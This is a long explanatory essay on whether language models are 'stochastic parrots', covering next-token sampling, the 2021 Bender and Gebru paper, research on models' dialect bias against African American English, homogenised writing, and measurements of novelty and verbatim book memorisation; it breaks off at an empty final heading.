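# Whether Language Models Merely Reproduce Language Without Communicative Intent

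## The claim and the background it needs

"Stochastic parrot" describes language models, the programs at the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a survey of the risks of ever larger models by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. To parrot is to repeat without understanding, and "stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution. On this description, a language model recombines pieces of its training text by probability, without intending to tell anyone anything. Supporters of the phrase treat it as a plain statement of how the technology works. Critics tend to treat it as a failed prediction about what the technology could never do. They are partly arguing about different things, because the phrase combines several claims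 that need different evidence.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a text, called the prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known large language model when Bender and Gebru were writing, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A separate and much simpler procedure then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

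Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and only four tokens have any real chance of coming next (the numbers are invented).

| Next token | Probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Sydney | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.14 |
| located | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.11 |

A draw from the first column of numbers gives "Sydney" about one time in eight. The next computation then starts from "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the likeliest continuations may well build on the error. The other two columns show the effect of a setting called temperature, written T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. As T approaches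 zero, the draw becomes certain to return the most likely token. So "stochastic" describes the drawing step, where an operator can reduce or remove the randomness, and explains little about where the probabilities come from.

A language model's probabilities come from pretraining. They depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers (175 billion of them in GPT-3) that start out random. The training software takes a passage that somebody wrote, gives the model the beginning, and checks what probability it assigned to the token that actually followed. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the passage continues with "Canberra" and the model assigned it 0.80, the penalty is 0.22; at 0.10 it would have been 2.30. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over hundreds of billions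 of tokens. The penalty does not depend on whether the passage is true. If a web page wrongly has "Sydney" in place of "Canberra", training on that page raises the probability of "Sydney".

A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. If asked for the capital of Australia, it may produce another quiz question, because many web pages list quiz questions one after another. Developers therefore add a further stage, post-training, in which they train the model on sample conversations and adjust it towards answers that human raters preferred or that fit written principles. They also reward it for completing tasks a computer can check, such as getting a sum right or writing a program that runs. The model still produces text one token at a time, but its probabilities now reflect which answers earned a reward as well as what a writer on the web would have put next. Bender and Gebru's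 paper defines a language model as a system trained on "string prediction tasks". That definition covers all of the training for the 2020 version of GPT-3, but only the first stage for a 2026 chatbot.

People usually use a product built around a model. The surrounding software may add hidden instructions to the prompt, fetch search results, run code that the model has written and feed back the output, or block some answers. In *🎯🦜* (2026), a sentence-by-sentence reading of the 2021 passage, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio gives the example of a chatbot with access to a railway timetable, which can confirm that a train has left. He grants that this makes the product more useful but thinks it changes little about meaning, since the model receives the train's status as more text.

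### The passage itself

Most of the 2021 paper is about the energy that training consumes, the biases in text scraped from the web, and the research effort spent on beating benchmarks. The parrot metaphor appears late, in a section on why readers take machine-made text to be meaningful. Bender and colleagues begin that section with human conversation, in which people make sense of each other's words by working out what the speaker believes and intends, against a background that both know they share. Readers do the same with an absent author, forming a partial picture of whoever wrote the text. To show what happens when there is no such author, the paper reprints GPT-3's fluent biography of the leader of the Wagner mercenary group, including the battalions he had commanded in Chechnya and Abkhazia.

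Bender and colleagues' central claim is that a language model's text is "not grounded in communicative intent", or in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. They reason that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", and that the machine cannot do so. They argue that if one side of an exchange has no meaning to convey, the understanding the reader seems to reach is an illusion produced by the reader's own command of language. They conclude that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". Linguistic forms are the observable side of language, the letters or sounds, as opposed to what someone means by them.

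According to a footnote, a larger system that steers a language model's output towards a topic or style does not thereby have communicative intent. The proposed test for telling steering from intent is whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

The reason given for the central assertion looks weak as stated because, as Salvaggio points out, much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners. He suggests instead that the data preserve the form of those exchanges but not the intent behind them. That is a better premise, but it takes a further argument to show that a system trained on data without intent must also lack intent. He finds it hardest to accept the claim that these systems have no model of the reader, since an entire industry tunes its models to please an imagined reader.

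### The dispute at Google and the spread of the phrase

Similar ideas predate the phrase. In July 2020 the philosopher Regina Rini described GPT-3 as a statistical distillation of what millions of people have written, in an essay for *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a symposium on the philosophy site Daily Nous. In Rini's account, someone typing to it meets the spirit of the age rather than an individual mind. Bender and Gebru's paper began a little later as private messages on Twitter. It grew to seven authors, five of them at Google, and passed the company's internal review before submission in October, according to a talk, Bender (2022), *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. In late November the Google executive Megan Kacholia asked Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, to retract the paper or take the Google names off it. She made the request in a last-minute video meeting, according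 to Simonite (2021), *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. Gebru objected, and her employment ended on December 2. Bender calls this a firing, while Google maintained that it had accepted a resignation. Within two weeks more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition in protest, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. The paper came out that March with four names on it, the last of them Mitchell's, given as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" with the affiliation "The Aether".

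Many people thus heard of the paper as a news story before they could read it, and the phrase soon spread independently of the text. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". The American Dialect Society made the phrase its AI-related word of the year for 2023. In an interview, *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalled that she and her co-authors had felt on thin ice with that part of the paper. In late 2020 most language models were components of other systems, such as speech transcription, where they ranked candidate sentences by how much each resembled the training text. The use that Bender and her co-authors were warning about, generating text for people to read, had barely begun.

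### Five claims in one phrase

The passage and its footnote contain at least five claims.

The reproduction claim is that a model's output consists of forms from its training data, recombined according to probability. Researchers can measure how far this is true.

Absence of intent is the claim that no communicative intention lies behind a language model's output. In the philosopher Paul Grice's standard analysis, a speaker with such an intention means to affect an audience, partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention.

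To say that a model's output lacks meaning is a further claim. It may concern speaker meaning, which is what someone means by an utterance on a particular occasion, or conventional meaning, which is what the words mean in the language regardless of who produces them. The 2021 passage does not distinguish between the two. It relies on an earlier argument by Bender and Alexander Koller, best known for its thought experiment about an eavesdropping octopus, that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone.

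Readers' projection is a psychological claim that people imagine an author with intentions where there is none. Much of it could hold even if some machines did have intentions, since readers might still imagine the wrong ones.

Absence of accountability is the claim that nobody is responsible for the text. A court or legislature could make that claim false without any change to the model's parameters.

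The 2021 passage combines these claims, but one can be true without the others, as a recorded announcement at a railway station shows. A computer joins clips of an actor's voice: "the train at platform", "four", "is for", "Leeds". The computer only reproduces language and intends nothing, yet the announcement has a conventional meaning and is either true or false. Passengers can reasonably rely on it, and the railway company is responsible if they end up in the wrong town. A defender of the passage can fairly reply that the staff who set up the system supplied the intention in advance. This is a real difference from a chatbot, whose sentences nobody planned, but the reply depends on whose intention is behind the words, not on whether they were copied. Wedding vows are the opposite case, because the couple mean what they say even though they repeat somebody else's words exactly.

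In general use the phrase has picked up more claims still. One attempt to sort them, from 2026, arrives at seven:

- a model merely tracks which token tends to follow which;
- it lacks the internal operations that make up reasoning;
- its competence is a surface pattern that will break on unfamiliar input;
- it cannot revise its beliefs, because its parameters stay fixed after training;
- it takes no part in the social practice of giving reasons and answering for them;
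- it has no goals of its own;
- it lacks some extra ingredient, such as consciousness or a soul.

Of the claims on this list, the one about tokens counts as refuted, the one about answering for reasons as still standing, and the one about a soul as impossible to settle with evidence. The same chatbot can therefore be a stochastic parrot in one sense but not in another.

The verdict on tokens is right if the claim is that a model is a table of observed frequencies. GPT-3 reads up to 2,048 tokens at a time, which allows for more than 10^9,600 different contexts, and it trained on about 300 billion tokens. Nearly every long context is therefore absent from its training data, so its probabilities have to come from something more general than a count. But Bender and colleagues hardly claim that a model is such a table. They contrast older models that look back over about five words with newer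 ones that stay on topic for paragraphs. The sevenfold list also has no separate place for grounding, the connection between words and things outside language, or for readers' projection, the subject of the section that introduced the parrot. The five claims fit the 2021 passage better.

### What the authors now say the phrase is

In the 2025 interview, Bender said that "stochastic parrot" is "just a description" when applied to a language model, but dehumanising when applied to a person. Her May 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, adds that the phrase is neither an argument nor a hypothesis. She thinks it is better understood through the verb "to parrot" than through the bird, because actual parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind. "Stochastic" acknowledges that the output is seldom a verbatim copy. Altman has suggested that people are no different. Bender's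 answer, as quoted in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, is that people do reuse each other's phrases, but they do so with communicative intent and because the phrases mean something to them. Her distinction therefore rests on intent and meaning, since reproduction alone would not separate a model from a person.

Mitchell published her own clarification, *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*, in March 2026. She wrote that the phrase "stochastic parrot" applies to language models, not to an "AI system", which includes other components. She uses "parroting" to describe how a model is trained. It follows a text piece by piece and is rewarded for predicting the next piece, so that it can later reproduce short spans that are probable in their context. She adds that people associate fluent language with intelligence, and that the phrase was meant to name the mistake of inferring intelligence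 from fluency.

The two accounts differ somewhat in scope. In the interview, Bender applied the phrase to a product feature, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. According to the 2021 footnote, models inside larger systems also lack intent. Mitchell's narrower scope protects the description from some counterexamples, since what a chatbot achieves by running code or searching the web need not count against a claim about the bare model. But it also makes the description less informative about the systems people use.

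The phrase can be tested against evidence even if it is a description. Researchers can check whether a model's sentences are stitched from its training data by comparing the two. "Without any reference to meaning" is harder to test because the answer depends partly on a theory of meaning, but what researchers find inside the models is also relevant. The description could also be accurate for GPT-3, which had no post-training when Bender and Gebru wrote about it, and inaccurate for a model of 2026. Bender's formula, even if it fits the two words, does not fit the sentences that lead up to them. "It can't have been, because" introduces a reason, and anyone who relies on that reason is making an argument whose premises may be false.

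## Language models as models of a community's language

The claim that a language model reproduces language leaves open whose language it is. Developers have seldom been specific. OpenAI's researchers, for example, described GPT-3's training text as "a broad swath of internet data". In *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025) argue more exactly that every language model is a model of some variety of language. The idea comes from sociolinguistics, which studies how language differs between social groups and situations.

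### From varieties to models

They define a variety as a population of texts picked out by facts outside the language itself, chiefly who produced the texts, in what situation and when. "Text" covers speech and signing as well as writing. Differences in people's social background produce dialects, and differences in situation produce registers, such as the language of phone calls or contracts. Language also differs by period. Any combination of these factors can define a variety, such as Scottish novels written by women in the twentieth century or the speeches of a single politician. Varieties are nested within larger ones, and the boundaries between similar varieties are gradual.

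English exists only as its varieties, because each English sentence comes from a person of some background, in some situation, at some date. A training corpus is a sample of those sentences and contains far more of some varieties than of others. Pretraining fits the model's probabilities to that sample, so the model predicts best in the varieties that dominate the corpus. It also learns what the writers of those texts tended to say about everyone else.

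A linguist who thinks of language as knowledge in a speaker's head would reject the first step, but that matters little here, since a model learns from utterances either way. A bigger problem is that the conclusion is nearly true by definition. Grieve and colleagues hold that any collection of texts represents some variety, the smallest one that contains them all, so no corpus could be a counterexample. The claim becomes informative only once a developer says which variety a model is meant for. In Grieve and colleagues' example, a few conversations and emails from Britain do represent British English, "just not very well", and researchers can measure that kind of mismatch.

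Grieve and colleagues trace five familiar problems to such mismatches. They discuss social bias at most length and describe two forms of it. A model may serve some people worse because its training data contains little of their language. For example, a model trained only on American text would tend to misread a British "boot" or "underground". A model may also repeat stereotypes about people whom the corpus describes mostly in other people's words. In their account, domain adaptation, the further training that fits a model to a special use such as customer service, moves the model from a broad variety of language to a narrower one within it. This goes badly if the original corpus barely contained the narrower variety. Language change is a problem because a corpus always consists of past language.

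Their treatment of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as society wants, is less convincing. They argue that a society's values show up in how its members use language, so a corpus that balances a society's dialects and registers should also balance its values. But they concede that a perfectly balanced corpus of English would include racist text, and they suggest giving extra weight to some varieties. Somebody then has to decide which varieties should get that weight, and sociolinguistics cannot settle the question.

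The fifth problem is scale, or why models keep improving with more training data. Grieve and colleagues propose that more data has usually meant more varieties of language, and they predict that extra text will stop helping once it stops adding variety. Part of their evidence is that GPT-3 outperforms GPT-J, an open model of similar design, which they attribute to OpenAI's more careful choice of text. But the full GPT-3 has roughly thirty times as many parameters as GPT-J, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the data. The prediction can be tested by holding the size of a corpus fixed and changing its mix of varieties.

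### What a dialect signals

Suppose two tenants write to their landlord's chatbot about the same fault. One writes in mainstream American English and the other in African American English, which more than 30 million people speak. These invented messages use grammatical features that De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) describe in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*.

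| Mainstream English | African American English | Difference in grammar |
|---|---|---|
| My heat is off again. | My heat off again. | No form of "to be" |
| It cuts out at night. | It be cutting out at night. | "Be" marks something that happens regularly |
| Nobody answers the phone. | Don't nobody answer the phone. | Two negative words express one negation |
| Can you send somebody? | Can you send somebody? | None |

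The requests are the same, and both follow rules. "It be cutting out" means the heating fails repeatedly, whereas "it cutting out" would mean it is failing now. A reader who mistakes "be" for an error misses that the fault recurs, which a repair service would want to know.

The second message also gives most American readers an idea of who is writing. Sociolinguists use the term social meaning for what a form of speech signals about the speaker, beyond the sentence's subject matter. Readers may also apply a language ideology, a belief about which speech is correct, educated or proper. Linguists have known since William Labov's work in the early 1970s that African American English has its own consistent grammar, but the belief that it is broken English persists. De Timmerman and colleagues note that schools routinely assess children who speak it against mainstream norms, and that court reporters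 transcribe it far less accurately than their certification requires. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which a Black speaker gave an alibi in each dialect. Listeners judged him more criminal and less trustworthy when he used African American English.

A model can pick this up without having an opinion of either tenant, because the words that follow a sentence in the training text depend partly on what the writers thought of people who talk that way. Hofmann and colleagues mention web pages that parody African American English as an extreme case. A model trained on enough of these pages will assign a higher probability to insulting words near a sentence with this grammar.

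### Whose text the web contains

The 2021 paper had made much the same argument about data, though with more emphasis on power than on dialect. Bender and colleagues describe how web text is filtered at several stages. Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online. GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, was trained on pages linked from Reddit, where 67% of American users in 2016 were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. In surveys, women and girls made up between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. Harassment drives some people off the large platforms, and a crawler is less likely to find the small blogs they move to because few pages link to them.

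Cleaning narrows the sample further. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept the crawled pages that most resembled GPT-2's Reddit-linked data, Wikipedia and a collection of books. Another large corpus excludes every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly related to sex. This removes pornography, but also pages on which gay and transgender people write about themselves. Bender and colleagues conclude that racist and misogynistic views are more common in the data than in the population. Their evidence is about who writes and which pages are kept, and they don't measure the views directly.

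Social movements change how people talk, but a language model keeps the usage of its training data, an effect that Bender and colleagues call "value-lock". As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings more fully and more quickly, and improved articles about earlier cases. A model trained before these changes would have learnt the older, less complete accounts. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up. Retraining would only partly solve the problem, since each year's new text joins a much larger stock of old text. Movements that the media ignore also leave little text for a model to learn from.

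*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

### Dialect prejudice from 2024 to 2026

It was unclear whether models had learnt the social meaning of African American English, as well as its grammar, until Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method from sociolinguistics. In a matched-guise experiment, people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers replaced the recordings with 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a mainstream translation, and inserted both versions into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be". They then compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives as the next word. To use invented numbers, if "lazy" has a probability of 0.004 after the dialect version and 0.002 after the translation, the model associates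 the word twice as strongly with the dialect. None of the prompts mentioned race. A second set of tweets, not matched for meaning, gave broadly the same results.

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In the older models, the adjectives most strongly tied to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", all of which white Americans had chosen to describe Black Americans in surveys of 1933 and 1951. When asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives. The models linked speakers of the dialect with jobs such as cook and guard, and speakers of mainstream English with jobs such as professor and economist. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases for speakers of the dialect and 62.1% for speakers of mainstream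 English. For defendants guilty of murder, they favoured the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for speakers of the dialect and 22.8% for speakers of mainstream English.

Hofmann and colleagues describe these stereotypes as more negative than any ever recorded experimentally in humans. The two are not directly comparable, because the surveys explicitly asked people to choose adjectives for a named group, while the models responded to dialect alone. The difference in how the models responded to the two dialects does not depend on this comparison. Control tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text showed that a general penalty for non-standard writing could not explain that difference.

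The models in that study are now old, but newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) put yes-or-no questions about short texts to 19 models from nine companies, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Törnberg wrote 35 texts in both mainstream and African American English, with identical content. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers when a text switched from mainstream to African American English.

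| Question about the text or its writer | Change in "yes" answers (percentage points) | Models showing a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional in tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

Some of these answers may accurately describe a prejudice. A model that answers "no" to the question about professional tone could be right about what American employers count as professional. That does not excuse the answers on intelligence, or a hiring tool that acts on the answers. A more serious limitation is that Törnberg built the dialect texts by applying a list of features, which can make those features appear more often than they would in real speech, so the gaps may differ in size for ordinary writing.

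In a separate experiment, Törnberg signalled race through first names, and all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white ones, the reverse of what studies of human employers have found. He suggests that developers trained their models against the form of hiring bias that auditors look for, but not against bias based on dialect.

Other tests had similar results. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models score the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for twelve traits. The gaps between the dialects' scores widened when a model was shown both versions together, as it might be when ranking job applicants; for DeepSeek-V3, the standardised difference grew by about half on average. Naming the dialects in this side-by-side test widened the gaps further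 for two of the three models. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, also found that the label "German dialect speaker" produced more bias than the dialect itself. Both results seem to conflict with the flattering answers that Hofmann and colleagues got when they mentioned race. But they fit Törnberg's explanation if developers have worked on what models write about race and not on what they write about dialect.

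Models also tend not to write the dialect, even where it would be natural. De Timmerman and colleagues took 100 excerpts from recorded conversations between African American speakers and had three model set-ups write the next turn. A classifier found at least one of five dialect features in 5.0% to 7.5% of the models' turns, against 14% of the speakers' actual turns. The human figure rests on only 100 turns, and the models were small and from 2025. Ignorance of the grammar is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because the set-up that used the dialect least, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, was also the best at recognising it. It found 98% of the excerpts that contained a given feature.

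*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that mainstream continuations of a tweet were more predictable to six open models than dialect ones, even when the tweet began in dialect. This result calls for caution because another language model wrote the mainstream versions, and machine-written text tends to be predictable to other models. When the researchers asked the models which continuation fitted better, the results were more mixed. One of the six, Gemma 3, chose the dialect version 63% of the time after a dialect opening, and another was close to chance.

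### Writing that converges

Language models seem to produce much less varied text than they were trained on. If they only mirrored their training text, their output would be about as varied. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how students and three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The essays were written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and each had comments from a human expert and a revision by its author. The models revised the same first drafts using the same comments. The students made small changes that went in many directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays the same way and made them more alike. When the models made general revisions, pronouns fell by 40% to 60% and adjectives rose by 57% to 90%, while the students changed the frequency of any word class by less than about 5%. Asking the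 models for minimal edits reduced the effect only a little.

They also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with a chatbot available. Participants who let it do much of the writing were 69% more likely to write a neutral essay than those without a chatbot, and felt their essays were less in their own voice. But participants chose how much to rely on the chatbot, so people with weaker opinions may have used it more. The experiment with the 2021 essays does not have this problem.

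Similar results come from other kinds of writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers at a computing conference, summarises an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike. A review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), cites evidence that style is becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific journals, and notes that model-written text gives fewer clues about its author. In sociolinguistic terms, the text has lost some of its social meaning. This could help the tenant in the example, because a letter rewritten by a chatbot would escape the penalties that Törnberg measured, but the letter would no longer sound like her.

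### People reproduce patterns too

All this supports the view that models pick up a community's habits of speech along with its prejudices. But repeating other people's language does not rule out communicative intent, as wedding vows show, and people pick up whole patterns of speech as well as set phrases. Labov found that New Yorkers' pronunciation of "r" after a vowel varied systematically with social class, a pattern each speaker had learnt from others. A speaker who reproduced no established pattern would be impossible to understand. People also inherit prejudices from their community, and someone who repeats one usually intends to say it.

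Shifting between varieties of a language cannot show whether there is an intention behind the words, because both people and models do it. People adjust their speech to their audience, which looks like a choice made with the listener in mind. They may shift towards mainstream English with a stranger or an outsider, so De Timmerman and colleagues used only recordings of interviews by African American interviewers who knew the speaker well. But models also shift with context, as Gemma 3 did, and a system that only predicted the next word would do so too, since dialect tends to follow dialect in its training text. Whether there is an intention behind the words depends on what an intention requires, which the sociolinguistic account does not address. It also does not address how much of a model's output is copied word for word, or whether a community's shared patterns can carry a meaning that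 no individual intended.

Post-training creates a different difficulty for the account. Grieve and colleagues remark that the dialogue ChatGPT produces is less diverse and more artificial than everyday English conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the revised essays fell in a region of their map of meanings that contained no human essays. That map covers only student essays on a single topic, so other human writing, such as press releases, might well fall in the same region. Still, a chatbot's even, impersonal manner seems to owe a good deal to the answers that raters and scoring programs rewarded, and no group of speakers established it among themselves. Törnberg's result with names is harder to explain as imitation, because the models went in the opposite direction from human hiring decisions.

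Grieve and colleagues still count a chatbot's prose as a variety, since "texts produced with a chatbot" is a population of texts like any other, and they expect such varieties to multiply. But then it no longer follows from their account that a model produces the language of a community. The account fits a model straight out of pretraining well, and they limit their argument to that stage. For a chatbot of 2026, it describes the pretrained model, which post-training has since reshaped.

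### Choosing the data or limiting the model

The sociolinguistic account implies that developers should decide which variety of language a model is for and compose its training corpus accordingly, dialect by dialect and register by register. Bender and colleagues also want developers to choose what goes into a corpus, instead of taking everything and filtering out the worst, but the two proposals differ on size. In their 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues say developers should collect only as much text as they can afford to document, and should consider before they start whether a planned model serves the people it will affect. Developers might then decide to build a smaller model, or none. For Grieve and colleagues, more text is worth having as long as it adds varieties the corpus lacks.

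Developers who choose their training text deliberately face a shortage of everyday African American speech. The 48 interviews from which De Timmerman and colleagues drew their excerpts contain 354,412 words and other tokens, about a millionth of the amount used to train GPT-3. To give this speech a fair share of a corpus that size, developers would have to record much more of it or count each sentence many times. A further round of training on the dialect alone would need less material. Limiting a model's size also has a drawback. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models showed stronger covert stereotypes about speakers of African American English but predicted the dialect better, so a smaller model might insult the tenant less but misinterpret her more often.

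Neither remedy changes post-training, where some of the problem arises. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a finding that reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, tend to give lower scores to text in African American English. Attempts to correct finished models have had mixed success. Kondapally and colleagues trained one to give both versions of a tweet the same score, which narrowed the gap on about half of the traits and widened it on others. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports better results from adjusting a model's internal activity while it ran. The adjustment required no new training and raised the share of dialect continuations chosen after a dialect opening by 18 to 24 percentage points.

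However, speakers may not want a chatbot that talks like them. De Timmerman and colleagues cite one study in which Black users felt alienated both when a writing tool failed to recognise their dialect and when it tried to imitate it. In another, speakers of African American English gave chatbots lower ratings the more features of the dialect the chatbots used. Using the dialect signals membership of a community, so a chatbot that uses it signals a membership it does not have.

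## How much of the output is copied and how much is new

People use "reproduce" both for reciting a page of a novel word for word and for picking up a community's habits of speech without repeating any of its sentences. Language models can do both. Disputes about the parrot metaphor often stall on this ambiguity, because one side points to a novel that a model can recite, the other points to a model's proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before, and both are correct about the facts.

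### Four senses of "reproduce"

| What the model does | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies word for word | A page of *1984* | A match with a training document that is too long to be chance |
| Recombines fragments | A new complaint letter made of stock phrases | The short word sequences occur in the training text, but the whole letter does not |
| Follows a learned pattern with new content | "She blicked it yesterday", given the invented verb "to blick" | The pattern holds for words or facts that the training text cannot have contained |
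| Produces a result absent from the training data | A proof of an open problem | The result passes an independent test of correctness, and no earlier text contains it |

A single text can fit more than one row. A new proof is full of phrases such as "it suffices to show", so its wording may be largely recombined even if its result is new. Results need to be tested for correctness as well as novelty, because even a string of random letters is new in the sense that it is absent from the training data.

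Bender and colleagues (2021) describe a language model as stitching together sequences of linguistic forms. This description fits recombination best. Verbatim copying is the extreme case, where a single fragment makes up the whole text. The description fits pattern-following less well, because a rule such as "add -ed for the past" also applies to words no one has written before.

### Counting new word sequences

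Researchers usually measure novelty with n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. They calculate what share of the n-grams in the output never occurs in the training corpus. Suppose the whole corpus is two sentences, "The tenant reported a broken boiler" and "The landlord repaired a broken window", and the model writes "The landlord reported a broken window".

| n | Sequences in the output | Absent from the corpus | Share that is new |
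|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 ("landlord reported") | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The same sentence counts as entirely old or entirely new depending on n, so a novelty figure means little without the value of n and a comparison with human writing. The measure also doesn't account for whether a sentence makes sense. If the model had written its sentence backwards, "window broken a reported landlord the", every two-word sequence would have been new.

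Two earlier studies compared models' text with human writing, and neither found a model that only copied. In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-2 and three smaller models. The models' text was less novel than human text over short stretches but at least as novel in larger structures, such as the shape of whole sentences. The models also occasionally copied passages of more than 1,000 words. In 2024 William Merrill and colleagues found nearly the reverse in the Pythia family of open models, whose text was more novel than human writing in sequences of up to four tokens and less novel in longer ones. Larger models and less random sampling both produced fewer new sequences. The two studies used different models and corpora, and each result also depends on how much of the human sample's wording was already in the corpus.

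New wording is a poor guide to whether writing is any good. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim et al., 2025), 26 professional writers judged expressions in short passages of fiction. Half of the passages in the main study came from the *New Yorker* and half from two open models with public training data. An expression counted as creative if it made sense, suited its context and seemed original. Among the quarter of expressions with the rarest wording relative to the training data, about 91% of judgements were "not creative". This figure includes the human passages, so it is evidence against the measure more than against the models. Some expressions that the writers admired, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here", used very common word sequences.

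In the two open models' passages, expressions with rarer wording were less likely to suit their context, while the human passages showed no such relation. In a small follow-up, GPT-5 produced a new phrase when it had a character say blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". However, expressions by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 had about half the odds of counting as creative that human ones did, though each model wrote only five passages.

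### Tracing text to its source

Anyone can now search for the sources of some models' words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from the OLMo models with all 4.6 trillion tokens of their training data in about four and a half seconds. It highlights word-for-word matches and links to the documents that contain them. In a Tolkien-style story, it matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. In a correct answer to a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, it found one line of the calculation verbatim in the post-training data.

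The matching line in the second example calculates how many ways there are to choose four things from ten. This calculation appears in many textbooks, so getting it right is weaker evidence of reasoning than it may seem, though the model still had to place it correctly in an answer to a particular problem. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. The highlights also don't measure the rate of copying, because the tool displays only the longest and most unusual matches.

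Exact matching can also miss copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the same tool on code whose variables had been renamed. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens but poorly on those longer than fifteen, because each changed name breaks the match. Most of the longer n-grams in such code would count as new, even though a programmer would call the code copied. So n-gram novelty is an upper limit on how original the wording is, and the real amount is probably lower.

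### How much of a book a model can recite

The best evidence of verbatim copying comes from research prompted by copyright lawsuits. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. It counted a 50-token stretch as memorised if the model, given the text just before it, had at least a one in a thousand chance of producing it exactly. That chance is high enough to indicate memorisation because a model is very unlikely to produce the exact wording unless it has stored it. The control was a novel published after Meta's Llama 3.1 was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and well-known quotations, at most one of the novel's roughly 62,000 stretches had even a one in ten quadrillion chance of being reproduced exactly.

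By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B, the largest Llama model in the study, had memorised about 0.6% of passages sampled from a collection of nearly 200,000 books. The share varied widely between books. The model had memorised effectively all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, but less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel whose author was suing Meta. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered between 4.0% and 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from four commercial chatbots, but 10% or less in most of its tests across eleven copyrighted books.

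These figures measure what a model can recite when a researcher asks for it. Ordinary answers may contain copied text much less often. A model's size also limits how much text it can store. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, and Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models on some 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60,000 gigabytes of text. Even with excellent compression, most of that text will not fit. The books that models do store whole tend to be famous ones that other web pages quote at length. Copying therefore can't explain language models' output in general, but models do store some text, contrary to the common claim by defendants in these lawsuits that they hold only abstract statistics.

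### The mathematics of autumn 2026

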